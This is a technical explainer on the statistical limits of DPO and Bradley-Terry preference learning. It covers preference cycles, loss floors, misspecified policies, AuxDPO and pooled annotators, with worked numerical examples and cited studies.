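Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Each comparison in the dataset pairs two responses drawn uniformly from the three, with replacement, so a third of the comparisons pair a response with itself and carry no information. Each preference has log-odds of $\log 2$, or 0.69. These log-odds sum to $3\log 2$, or 2.08, around the cycle, but they would have to sum to zero if each were the difference between two responses' scores.

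The model minimises its loss by giving all three responses the same score. At the minimum, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. Each response here wins two-thirds of the time against one rival and one-third against the other, which averages to a half. Equal scores match that average, and because the loss is convex, no other set of score gaps gives as low a loss. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair. The KL divergence between 2/3 and 1/2 is 0.057, and two-thirds of the comparisons involve different responses, so the lowest excess loss is about 0.038.

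Three random draws give three different responses with probability 2/9, and otherwise the triangle sum is zero, so triangle-curl is $\tfrac29\times2.08^2$, or 0.96. The upper bound is then 0.040, and the lower bound, with $\delta$ at its limit of 1/3, is 0.018. The lower bound is loose mainly because the last step of the proof replaces $\delta(1-\delta)$ with the smaller $\delta^2$. Without that replacement it would be 0.036, close to the true value.

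Estimation error comes on top. Three scores have two independent gaps, and each adds about $1/(2n)$ to the expected excess loss, or $1/n$ in all. The total can be compared with that of a predictor that learns a separate rate for each of the three pairs, whose only error is about $1.5/n$:

| Comparisons | Excess loss with scores | Excess loss with a separate rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
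| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.038 | 0.0000015 |

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million lowers DPO's excess loss by only 0.001.

With unlimited data, DPO gives the responses equal scores and so leaves the reference policy unchanged on this prompt. With limited data, sampling error creates a spurious preference among them. At 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of each fitted score gap is about 0.11, and with $\beta=0.1$ an error of that size changes the odds between two responses by a factor of three. More data shrinks the spurious preference, but which response it favours still depends only on chance.

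A model that distinguishes responses more finely does not help with this cycle either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why by splitting the excess loss from the same cycle into two parts. Embedding loss arises when a model's internal features do not distinguish two responses, and agreement cost arises when no scores fit the preferences between responses that the features do distinguish. If the features do not distinguish A from C, the two must share a score, and the average preference between that merged pair and B is 50%. The whole 0.038 is then embedding loss, and all of it becomes agreement cost if the features distinguish all three responses.

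Dong and colleagues extend the split to DPO and prove that lower bounds on its two parts move in opposite directions as features become richer. In their experiments on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. That minimum must come from the way the scores were obtained, because richer features leave every earlier scoring rule available and so cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. In the DPO experiments, for instance, Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within groups of responses instead of refitting them.

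### A failure without a cycle

Cycles are the most familiar case in which a single score fails, but it can also fail when the majorities give a consistent ranking. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. A Bradley-Terry model requires the log-odds around the triangle to sum to zero, but here they sum to $0.85+0.85-0.85=0.85$. For the model to fit with the other two rates unchanged, A would have to beat C about 84% of the time.

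With the same uniform sampling, A's average win rate against the other two is 70% and B's is 50%. The scores that match these averages put A above B by 0.58 and B above C by 0.58. The predicted win rates are 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. The scores order every pair correctly but miss each probability by about six percentage points. Triangle-curl is 0.16, and the lowest excess loss is about 0.0056, below the upper bound of 0.0066. That loss is about one-seventh of the floor for the cycle, but more data does not reduce it.

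A cycle of majority preferences always rules out a Bradley-Terry model, but the absence of cycles does not guarantee that one exists. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) analyse a weaker requirement, that a response preferred by a majority should have the higher score. Assuming no exact ties, they prove that such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle, and that any longer cycle includes three responses that themselves form a cycle. A reward function can therefore meet this requirement in the 70% example but not in the two-thirds cycle.

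Whether the weaker standard is good enough depends on how the developer uses the scores. Choosing the best of several candidate responses requires only their order. DPO also uses the size of the gaps between scores, which it converts into probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, the fitted scores multiply the reference policy's odds of A over B by about 320, whereas fitting that 70% preference by itself would multiply them by nearly 5,000. People prefer A to C just as strongly, but the fitted scores multiply those odds by about 100,000. The policy would therefore treat two equally strong preferences very differently, and a million more comparisons would only make the estimates of those multipliers more precise.

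### Accuracy at ordering pairs

Wills and colleagues measure order separately, using what they call contextual preference accuracy. This is the share of comparisons in which labellers prefer the response that training has made more probable relative to the other, compared with the reference policy. A comparison gets half credit if training has not changed the ratio of the two probabilities.

This is a narrow measure. If the reference policy favours a bad response by 100 to one and training cuts the ratio to ten to one, the pair counts as correctly ordered, though the model still usually gives the bad response. Wills and colleagues say that high accuracy does not show that responses have improved.

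The inequality used earlier limits the shortfall in accuracy to the square root of twice the excess loss. The proof starts from the fact that ordering a pair wrongly reduces accuracy on that pair by at most twice the distance between the true and predicted preference rates. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence, and averaging over pairs gives the inequality.

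The inequality gives only an upper limit on the shortfall in accuracy. In the 70% example, the limit is 0.11 but the actual shortfall is zero, so a model can order responses perfectly despite a permanent excess loss. In the cycle, the limit is 0.27 but the actual shortfall is 0.11, because the best possible accuracy is 0.61 and equal scores achieve 0.50, counting each response's comparisons with itself as half right.

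Some unequal scores are more accurate than equal ones. Scoring A slightly above B and B slightly above C gets two of the three pairs right, for an accuracy of 0.54, and barely raises the loss. The reverse order gets only one pair right, at much the same loss. Wills and colleagues prove that minimising the logistic loss also maximises accuracy, but their theorem applies to predictors that can treat every pair separately. When a model must use scores, minimising the loss may not maximise accuracy.

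### Datasets that always fit

Some ways of building a dataset make the curl zero whatever the responses are like. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model always fits when, for a given prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected response comes independently from another, $p_-$. The responses $y$ and $y'$ can then appear together in two ways: with $y$ chosen, which has probability $p_+(y)\,p_-(y')$, or with $y'$ chosen, which has probability $p_+(y')\,p_-(y)$. The odds that $y$ is the chosen one are

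$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}=\frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')}.$$

Taking logarithms gives a difference between two scores, each equal to $\log(p_+/p_-)$ for its response.

Some preference datasets pair a large model's response with a small model's and label the large model's as preferred. If the two models answer independently and nobody filters the pairs by comparing the answers, a single score fits the data exactly. That score is the logarithm of the ratio between the large model's probability of writing the response and the small model's. Datasets like Olmo 3's come close to meeting these conditions. DPO can represent such preferences, but it learns to favour whatever the large model is more likely to write than the small one. This includes the large model's characteristic mistakes, and more pairs made the same way will reinforce them.

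The guarantee can fail when a dataset mixes sources. One source might always supply A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one, a second might supply B over C, and a third C over A. Each source satisfies the condition, but the combined preferences form a cycle.

The converse of the theorem holds only partly. If a Bradley-Terry model fits a set of preference rates, then some dataset with independent winners and losers has those same rates, but the winners and losers in the real dataset may not be independent. When people judge two responses sampled from one model, the winner and the loser usually depend on each other, because a response's chance of winning depends on its opponent. The theorem guarantees nothing about the curl in such data, so the size of the curl has to be measured.

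### How much curl real preferences have

The main objection is that real preferences might break the condition so slightly that the floor doesn't matter, and the theory cannot rule this out. Liu and colleagues prove that when at least three labellers rank responses at random, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Their proof covers uniformly random rankings and a family of moderately uneven ones. But triangle-curl is an average over triples, so one cycle among thousands of triples hardly changes it.

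Measuring curl is harder than counting cycles. The next table gives the chance that three independent votes, one on each pair, form a cycle in either direction.

| True preference rates | Triangle sum | Lowest excess loss | Votes that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs 50% | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| A over B 70%, B over C 70%, A over C 84% | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| A over B, B over C, A over C, all 70% | 0.85 | 0.0056 | 21% |
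| A over B, B over C, C over A, all 67% | 2.08 | 0.038 | 33% |

Responses that people cannot tell apart produce more cyclic votes than the 70% example, even though a Bradley-Terry model fits the votes on those responses perfectly and does not fit the 70% example at all. The raw cycle rate therefore mixes real inconsistency with ordinary disagreement.

Most published measurements of intransitive preferences come from language models acting as judges, which are relevant here because such judges now label many preference datasets. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had judges compare several models' answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. They ran every comparison in both orders to offset the judges' position bias. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models' answers were intransitive on 4% of instructions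 when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% in every case, close to the 25% that coin flips would give.

Xu and colleagues also measured how far each win rate was from the one a Bradley-Terry model would infer from the other two, which is similar to triangle-curl. By that measure, too, GPT-3.5-Turbo was about twice as inconsistent as GPT-4-Turbo. Both judges are now old, and the better one was much more consistent, so these rates may overstate the problem for current judges.

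Cycle rates vary widely among somewhat newer judges, however. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements of long answers, 12.2% of Llama 4 Scout's and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Their dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences, but they tested only the model judges for cycles.

Cycles can also be widespread even when their average rate is low. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports average violation rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for four judges scoring texts on qualities such as coherence and fluency. Yet between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one violation, depending on the judge and the quality. In a DPO dataset, that pattern would mean a small floor on many prompts rather than a large one on a few.

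Researchers disagree about what the cycles are. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) treats most of them as noise, because removing cycles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. This is some evidence for noise, but removing real cycles would also make the data easier for a single score to fit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model switches between several coherent orderings, and that cycles appear only when its answers are pooled, as they can when a dataset pools different people. Collecting more labels per pair will average away cycles caused by random errors in individual votes, but it will make cycles in the underlying preference rates clearer.

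The best evidence on human preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested whether a Bradley-Terry model could have produced the site's votes on 129 models and rejected that hypothesis (p = 0.001). They then compared methods for predicting the next vote. Elo, which gives each model one score, had an average loss of 0.6607. A method that tracked a separate win rate for every pair of models can represent any cycle, but it did slightly worse, with a loss of 0.6619.

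This is the strongest support for the objection, and it has two explanations. One is that the departure from Bradley-Terry is real but tiny, and detectable only because there were about 1.5 million votes. The other is that more flexible methods have more to estimate. Single scores for 129 models require estimating only 128 differences, but there are 8,256 pairs, with an average of about 180 votes each. Tang and colleagues show in simulations that simple scores predict better when data are sparse, even if the true preferences do not fit them, and that more flexible methods predict better when data are dense. In their data on the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 competitors, both flexible methods beat Elo, with losses of 0.6847 and 0.6853 against 0.6898. A developer may therefore do well to leave some curl unmodelled when comparisons are few, but perhaps not when there are many more.

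The Arena result also concerns whole models rather than responses to one prompt, and averaging over prompts can hide inconsistency. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on some instructions, but its average preferences among 20 models contained no cycle. DPO compares responses to the same prompt, without this averaging.

As a rough estimate, if one triple in 20 resembled the two-thirds cycle and the rest had no curl, triangle-curl would be about 0.22 and the floor on the excess loss at most 0.009. That floor is small, but the estimation error of a single gap falls to the same level after only about 55 labels. A low cycle rate also does not guarantee a low floor. If the higher-ranked of any two responses in a long list wins exactly 70% of the time, however far apart they are ranked, the list has no majority cycles, but its triangle-curl is 0.72, more than three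 times as high.

No practical tool yet settles the matter for a given dataset. Wills and colleagues list an estimator of triangle-curl as future work. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) may offer the nearest existing method, which splits paired comparisons into a part that a ranking explains and a cyclic part built from a small number of elementary cycles. Models that can represent cycles also exist. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests one, but on cycles constructed by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so the test cannot show how common cycles are in ordinary preferences.

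Part of the difficulty is statistical, because estimating a squared sum of log-odds requires repeated labels on all three pairs, and sampling error always inflates the result. With 20 labels on each pair and rates near 70%, the error adds about 0.7 to the squared sum, as much as the true value in the 70% example. With 100 labels on each pair, it adds about 0.14. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite.

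## Policies that cannot express the reward behind the preferences

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, so triangle-curl is zero and a true reward $r^*$ determines the preference probabilities for every comparison. DPO can still converge to the wrong policy, because a language model with a fixed number of weights can represent only some implicit rewards, and if $r^*$ is not among them, DPO learns a different one.

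### Projection onto the expressible rewards

A reward function assigns a number to every pair of prompt and response. If there are $m$ such pairs, the function is a point in a space of $m$ dimensions. Each setting of a model's $d$ adjustable weights gives one implicit reward, and together these rewards form a surface of at most $d$ dimensions within that space. In this picture, as Gopalan and colleagues show, the limit of DPO described earlier is a projection of $r^*$ onto the surface:

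$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_\beta}\;\sum_{x,a,b} n_{x,a,b}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{r^*}_{x,a,b}\,\|\,p^{r}_{x,a,b}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_\beta$ is the set of expressible implicit rewards, $n_{x,a,b}$ is the number of comparisons in the dataset between responses $a$ and $b$ to prompt $x$, and $p^r$ is the preference rate that the reward $r$ predicts.

The counts matter only if $r^*$ lies off the surface, as in the earlier example of two kinds of pair that a model could not tell apart. Even then, multiplying every count by ten does not move the minimum.

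### Three responses and one weight

Gopalan and colleagues use an example with one prompt and three responses to show how bad the substitute can be. The responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable weight, $\theta$, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta=0$, so it produces each response a third of the time and its mean reward is 1.

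Under this policy, making A more likely always makes B less likely. The implicit reward gap is $\beta\theta$ for A over C, $-\beta\theta$ for B over C and $2\beta\theta$ for A over B, while the true gaps are 1, 2 and −1. With $\beta=1$, the comparisons of A with C pull $\theta$ towards 1, those of A with B pull it towards −0.5, and those of B with C pull it towards −2. The population loss is lowest where these pulls balance:

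$$w_{AC}\big[\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(1)\big]+2w_{AB}\big[\sigma(2\theta)-\sigma(-1)\big]+w_{BC}\big[\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(-2)\big]=0,$$

where each $w$ is that pair's share of the comparisons. The next table gives the solutions for several datasets. It also shows the best policy in the class, which two-stage RLHF would reach if it learned the true reward and optimised perfectly.

| Policy | $\theta$ | Mean reward | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
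|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A–C | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, 50 A–C for every 5 A–B and 5 B–C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

When comparisons of A with C dominate, DPO makes the best response the least likely of the three, and the trained policy is worse than the one it started from. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO lowers the mean reward once A–C comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward cannot lower the mean reward this way, because a policy with a lower mean reward than the reference policy would also incur a KL penalty and so score worse than the unchanged model.

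More data in the same proportions makes the harmful result more certain. With 60 comparisons in the 50:5:5 mixture, the standard error of $\theta$ is about 0.22, so roughly one dataset in 30 would by chance push $\theta$ below zero, the right direction. With 6,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02 and this practically never happens. Changing the mixture to equal numbers reverses the direction of training without adding comparisons.

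In this example, the datasets that the model fits best produce the worst policies, so a low loss does not indicate a good policy. The lowest excess loss is about 0.14 with equal numbers of each comparison and 0.10 with the 50:5:5 mixture, and it approaches zero as the share of A–C comparisons approaches 100%.

Gopalan and colleagues state the result for large $\beta$, but the reversal happens at every $\beta$ here because the implicit reward gaps are exactly proportional to $\theta$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 makes $\theta$ ten times as large. With the 50:5:5 mixture, the policy then chooses A 98% of the time, with a mean reward of 0.98. With equal numbers, it chooses B about 99% of the time, with a mean reward of 1.97.

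### Which method does better with infinite data

A restricted policy also limits two-stage RLHF, since its second stage trains the same kind of policy. The separate reward model trained in the first stage may also be unable to express $r^*$. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods assuming infinite data and perfect optimisation, which excludes the finite-sample differences described earlier. They judge each final policy by its value, defined as its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

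| | Reward model can express $r^*$ | Reward model cannot express $r^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express $\pi^*$** | Both methods reach $\pi^*$ | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot express $\pi^*$** | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win; they tie if both models can express the same rewards |

For the case where only the policy is too limited, Shi and colleagues use the same kind of one-weight policy as Gopalan and colleagues, but make A and B equally good. In one version, A and B each have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, $\beta$ is 1 and $\theta$ must stay between −2 and 2. The best policy in the class strongly favours either A or B, which makes C rare. With $\theta=2$, the value is about 9.9.

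When the data contain equal numbers of each pair, DPO never moves from $\theta=0$. Favouring A would fit the comparisons of A with C better, but it would worsen the predictions for B against C and for A against B, where people have no preference. The value stays at 8, the lowest of any policy in the class. Increasing the reward gap or changing $\beta$ does not help.

Online DPO does not help here either. Shi and colleagues tried a sampler called PILAF, which draws some pairs from the current policy and others from policies shifted towards and away from the reference policy. They prove that it makes online DPO's objective approximate the true value if the implicit reward is already close to the true one. That condition fails in this example, and the sampler returns $\theta$ to zero from any starting point. Drawing both responses from the current policy does the same.

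If the reward model is more restricted than the policy, two-stage RLHF has this difficulty instead of DPO. Suppose the reward model must score C exactly halfway between A and B, while the policy can take any form. The reward model then learns to give all three responses the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO does not use a separate reward model, so it reaches $\pi^*$. This case matters somewhat in practice because developers have often used reward models smaller than their policies. Shi and colleagues cite a 6-billion-parameter reward model used to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

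When neither the policy model nor the reward model can express the true reward, but both can express the same set of rewards, offline DPO and two-stage RLHF fit the same reward and end with the same policy. Online DPO can then beat both. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 for A, B and C, and the same limits on $\theta$, offline DPO stops at about $\theta=0.76$ because comparisons of B with C keep $\theta$ from rising further. Online DPO produces B less often as it learns to favour A, so those comparisons become rarer and $\theta$ rises to its limit of 2. This change in the proportions of the comparisons raises the value from about 15.6 to 20.3.

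If the two models fall short in different ways, neither method has a consistent advantage. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a more flexible reward model makes two-stage RLHF worse than DPO. The reward model learns reward gaps twice as large as the true ones, and the restricted policy then moves too far from the reference policy. All these examples use one prompt and three responses to prove that a result can occur, so they don't show how often it does.

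### Tests on GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues compared two-stage RLHF with online DPO in all four cases, using GPT-2 Large, the model from their sample-size experiment. A version of the same model trained to judge harmlessness supplied the true reward. This judge also served as the adequate reward model for two-stage RLHF. For the inadequate one, they froze every layer except the last block and the output, then trained the model on safety comparisons. They trained all the weights of the adequate policy but froze the first half of the inadequate policy's blocks. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

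Two-stage RLHF did better when only the policy was restricted, and DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted. DPO also did better when both were restricted, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model. With neither restricted, both methods have the same best policy in theory, but two-stage RLHF gained a clear advantage as the reward scale increased from 0.4 to 4. Shi and colleagues expected this too, since their approximation for online DPO becomes less accurate as rewards grow.

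These results fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of restricting the policy. Two-stage RLHF received exact numerical rewards in the two cases with an adequate reward model, whereas DPO learns from pairwise preferences. Two-stage RLHF also outperformed DPO at high reward scales when the policy was unrestricted, so the restriction may not explain all of its advantage in the restricted case. Freezing half the blocks limits what a model can express, but it can also make the model harder to train.

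For evidence on larger models, Shi and colleagues cite other groups' experiments. In one, online DPO improved little on offline DPO with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policy could not express the best solution. In another, DPO beat two-stage RLHF when the reward model was a briefly trained GPT-2 Large.

### Extra variables that absorb the mismatch

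Gopalan and colleagues propose a modification of DPO, called AuxDPO, that aims for the policy two-stage RLHF would find. It rests on an approximation for large $\beta$. When the penalty is strong, the trained policy stays close to the reference policy, and the surface of expressible rewards is nearly flat in that region. The best weights for two-stage RLHF are then approximately

$$\theta^*=\theta_0+\frac1\beta\,F^{\dagger}G\,r^*,$$

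where $\theta_0$ stands for the reference policy's weights. The matrix $G$ has one column for each pair of prompt and response, which records how a small change in each weight would alter that response's probability, scaled by how common the prompt is. The matrix $F$ measures how much the whole policy changes when the weights do, and $F^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse.

The true reward enters this formula only through $Gr^*$, so two-stage RLHF gives the same policy for any two rewards that differ by some $\delta$ with $G\delta=0$. AuxDPO adds such a $\delta$ to the implicit reward during training, subject to $G\delta=0$. In the flat approximation, $\theta$ and $\delta$ together can reproduce any reward, so the fit is exact and the proportions of the comparisons no longer matter.

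In the three-response example, $G$ is proportional to $(1,-1,0)$. The added rewards must therefore be equal for A and B, while C's can take any value. With $\beta=1$, matching the true rewards requires

$$1=\theta+\delta_A,\qquad 2=-\theta+\delta_A,\qquad 0=\delta_C,$$

which gives $\theta=-0.5$ and $\delta_A=1.5$. Gopalan and colleagues report $\theta=-0.50$ for AuxDPO with both the 50:5:5 mixture and equal numbers, and a mean reward of 1.20 in both cases.

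This corrects the direction of training but does not reach the best policy in the class, which has $\theta$ close to −1 and a mean reward of 1.42. The difference comes from the approximation. At $\beta=10$, the formula gives −0.050, close to the exact optimum of about −0.053. Gopalan and colleagues state in their conference slides that this part of the analysis is for $\beta$ much greater than 1, and the common setting is 0.1. The projection result, however, holds for any $\beta$.

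For a real dataset, AuxDPO adds two variables per training pair, one for each response. These belong to the training examples, so the finished model does not use them. For a big model, the full matrix $G$ would be too large to handle, so the algorithm penalises violations of $G\delta=0$ within each small batch of examples.

That shortcut weakens the link between the theory and the large-model experiments. A batch contains a handful of responses and the largest model has eight billion weights, so the columns of $G$ for those responses are almost certainly linearly independent. Only $\delta=0$ would then satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO would be the same as DPO. Gopalan and colleagues avoid this by adding a term that keeps $\delta$ away from zero. Any improvement might therefore come partly from an effect the proof does not cover, such as the extra variables absorbing label noise.

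### How much AuxDPO improves results

The main experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Gopalan and colleagues trained one group of models on a version of about 340,000 rows of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They trained another group on 80% of MMLU-Pro itself, with the correct answer as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They also tried identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative loss from Azar and colleagues, and DPOP, a DPO variant that encourages the model to keep chosen responses likely.

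| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the base model's scores in five of the ten subjects that Gopalan and colleagues list, including law, where accuracy fell from 27.3% to 23.6%. Training with AuxDPO raised scores in all ten. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model gives the better of two responses a higher probability. On this benchmark, the same DPO training lowered the accuracy of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by about 8% relative to the base model, while AuxDPO raised it by about 18%.

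These differences are large, but comparisons between DPO variants are often unstable. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares many variants on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five random seeds. IPO scored 2.6 percentage points above DPO and DPOP scored 3.9 points above it, but neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. AuxDPO was not among the variants listed. Its 12-point lead after training on UltraFeedback is much larger than that variation, but its lead of about five points after training on MMLU-Pro is less certain.

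A better test of the explanation is whether AuxDPO helps more when the policy is more restricted. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of trainable weights from 25% to 100%, with 20 random seeds for each setting. They also tried training only the last block, or only a small set of added weights (LoRA). AuxDPO's advantage was substantial in the two most restricted settings, as the theory predicts. Accuracy generally rose with the share of trainable weights, but improved little beyond 75%.

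### Whether large models are expressive enough

One could object that this problem affects a policy with one weight but not a model with billions. Gopalan (2025), in the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, argues that DPO is sound for infinitely expressive models but fails for real ones because they have finitely many parameters. But a finite number of parameters is weak evidence of failure on its own, because most of the rewards that a language model cannot express are arbitrary lists of numbers, and DPO needs to express only the reward behind people's actual preferences.

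A large model can probably express any implicit reward on the training data. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 12,000 weights for every response in UltraFeedback. If the gradients for those responses are independent, as they were likely to be within a batch, even small changes to the weights can produce any set of implicit rewards on them. The fitted policy may still do badly on new prompts, but it is then hard to tell whether the model cannot express the right reward or has only failed to learn it from the data.

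The best reply to the objection concerns what a policy has to represent. As in the two-token task described earlier, a language model must choose each token before it knows what will follow, whereas a reward model scores the finished response. Shi and colleagues, building on earlier work by Rafailov and others, write the optimal probability of the next token as

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\beta}\right),$$

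where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens so far. For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token, it is a kind of average over the ways the reference policy might continue:

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This is a token-level value function, and it depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The ambitious opening leads to a response with reward 1 in 1% of the reference policy's continuations and reward 0 in the rest, while the safe opening always leads to a reward of 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, $q^*$ is 0.54 for the ambitious opening and 0.50 for the safe one, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the ambitious opening by about 1.5. If only 0.5% of the reference policy's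 continuations from the ambitious opening had reward 1, its $q^*$ would be 0.47, and the optimal policy would cut those odds by a quarter. Every finished response has the same reward in both cases, so the same reward model could be used for both, but DPO's policy has to encode the difference.

Work on the gap between generating and checking answers supports the idea that rewards are often simpler than policies. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines several explanations for why methods with a separate reward model and fresh samples tend to outperform direct training on a fixed dataset. It notes that a reward model can lose information from the comparisons but cannot add any. It finds most support for the explanation that a fairly simple reward model is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal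 for simple rewards.

However, two-stage RLHF must also end with a language model that chooses one token at a time, so its policy may be equally unable to express $q^*$. Its advantage is that, with an accurate reward and successful optimisation, it finds the highest-value policy in its class, whereas DPO finds the one that best predicts the comparisons in the dataset. A policy that starts from the reference policy may also contain much of the information about likely continuations that $q^*$ requires. The token-level argument therefore makes a mismatch more plausible, but it does not show that a given large model has one or how much harm it would do.

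The objection is weakest when developers train only a small part of a model, because they chose that restriction and can relax it. For full training of a large model, the evidence is indirect. AuxDPO's advantage there suggests that something is wrong with standard DPO, but its large-model version departs too far from the theory to identify the cause. A direct test would label comparisons with a known reward, increase their number until DPO stopped improving, and then train the same model by reinforcement learning on that reward. If reinforcement learning reached a higher value, and retraining DPO on different proportions of the same pairs changed where it stopped, a restricted policy would be the likely reason.

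## Comparisons pooled from people who disagree

In the last section, all the labels were assumed to reflect one true reward. Here, every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but different annotators have different rewards. DPO fits a single set of scores to their pooled labels. The pooled preference rates may not fit any Bradley-Terry model, in which case some excess loss remains however much data is collected. If they do fit one, its scores may still differ from the annotators' average rewards, so DPO can reach the lowest possible loss while favouring a response that people value less on average.

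### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry annotators

Pooling averages people's preference rates, but the Bradley-Terry model requires log-odds to add across comparisons. Because the logistic function is curved, the log-odds of an average rate generally differ from the average of the log-odds.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not necessarily a Bradley-Terry model. In its example, one annotator has rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for three responses, and another has rewards of 1, 2 and 4. If each supplies half the labels, the second response beats the first 73% of the time, the third beats the second 81% of the time, and the third beats the first 92% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of the first two rates would add up to the log-odds of the third. Here the first two are 1.000 and 1.424,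 which sum to 2.424, but the third is 2.398.

That mismatch of 0.026 is too small to matter, because the two annotators rank the responses in the same order. Annotators who rank them differently can produce a much larger mismatch. In Condorcet's example, which Liu and colleagues use, a third of people rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B. If they all choose consistently, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. The two-thirds cycle analysed earlier can therefore arise even if nobody has cyclic preferences.

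### Short, medium and long summaries

A mixture that does fit a Bradley-Terry model can be more misleading, because the loss gives no sign of trouble. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader with different tastes in the length of a summary:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
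| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward. Types A and C each choose medium over short 73% of the time, and type B does so 5% of the time. The average is 50.3%, so medium wins narrowly. Type B's reward gap is three times as large as that of A or C, but it moves B's choices only about twice as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens as gaps grow.

Medium also beats long 50.3% of the time, and short and long are even. A Bradley-Terry model fits these rates perfectly, with medium scoring about 0.013 above the other two, so the triangle-curl and the lowest excess loss are both zero.

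Medium's edge over short reaches two standard errors at about 100,000 comparisons of the two. With 1,000 comparisons, a majority would favour medium only about 58% of the time, so DPO would often favour short by chance. With a million, the majority would practically always favour medium. More data therefore makes DPO more likely to prefer the option with the lower average reward.

The effect on the policy is small here. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that produces each length equally often, the DPO-trained policy produces medium summaries 36% of the time. The policy that best trades average reward against the KL penalty would produce them less than 2% of the time. The DPO-trained policy's mean reward is 1.21, slightly below the reference policy's 1.22, while the best policy's is 1.33.

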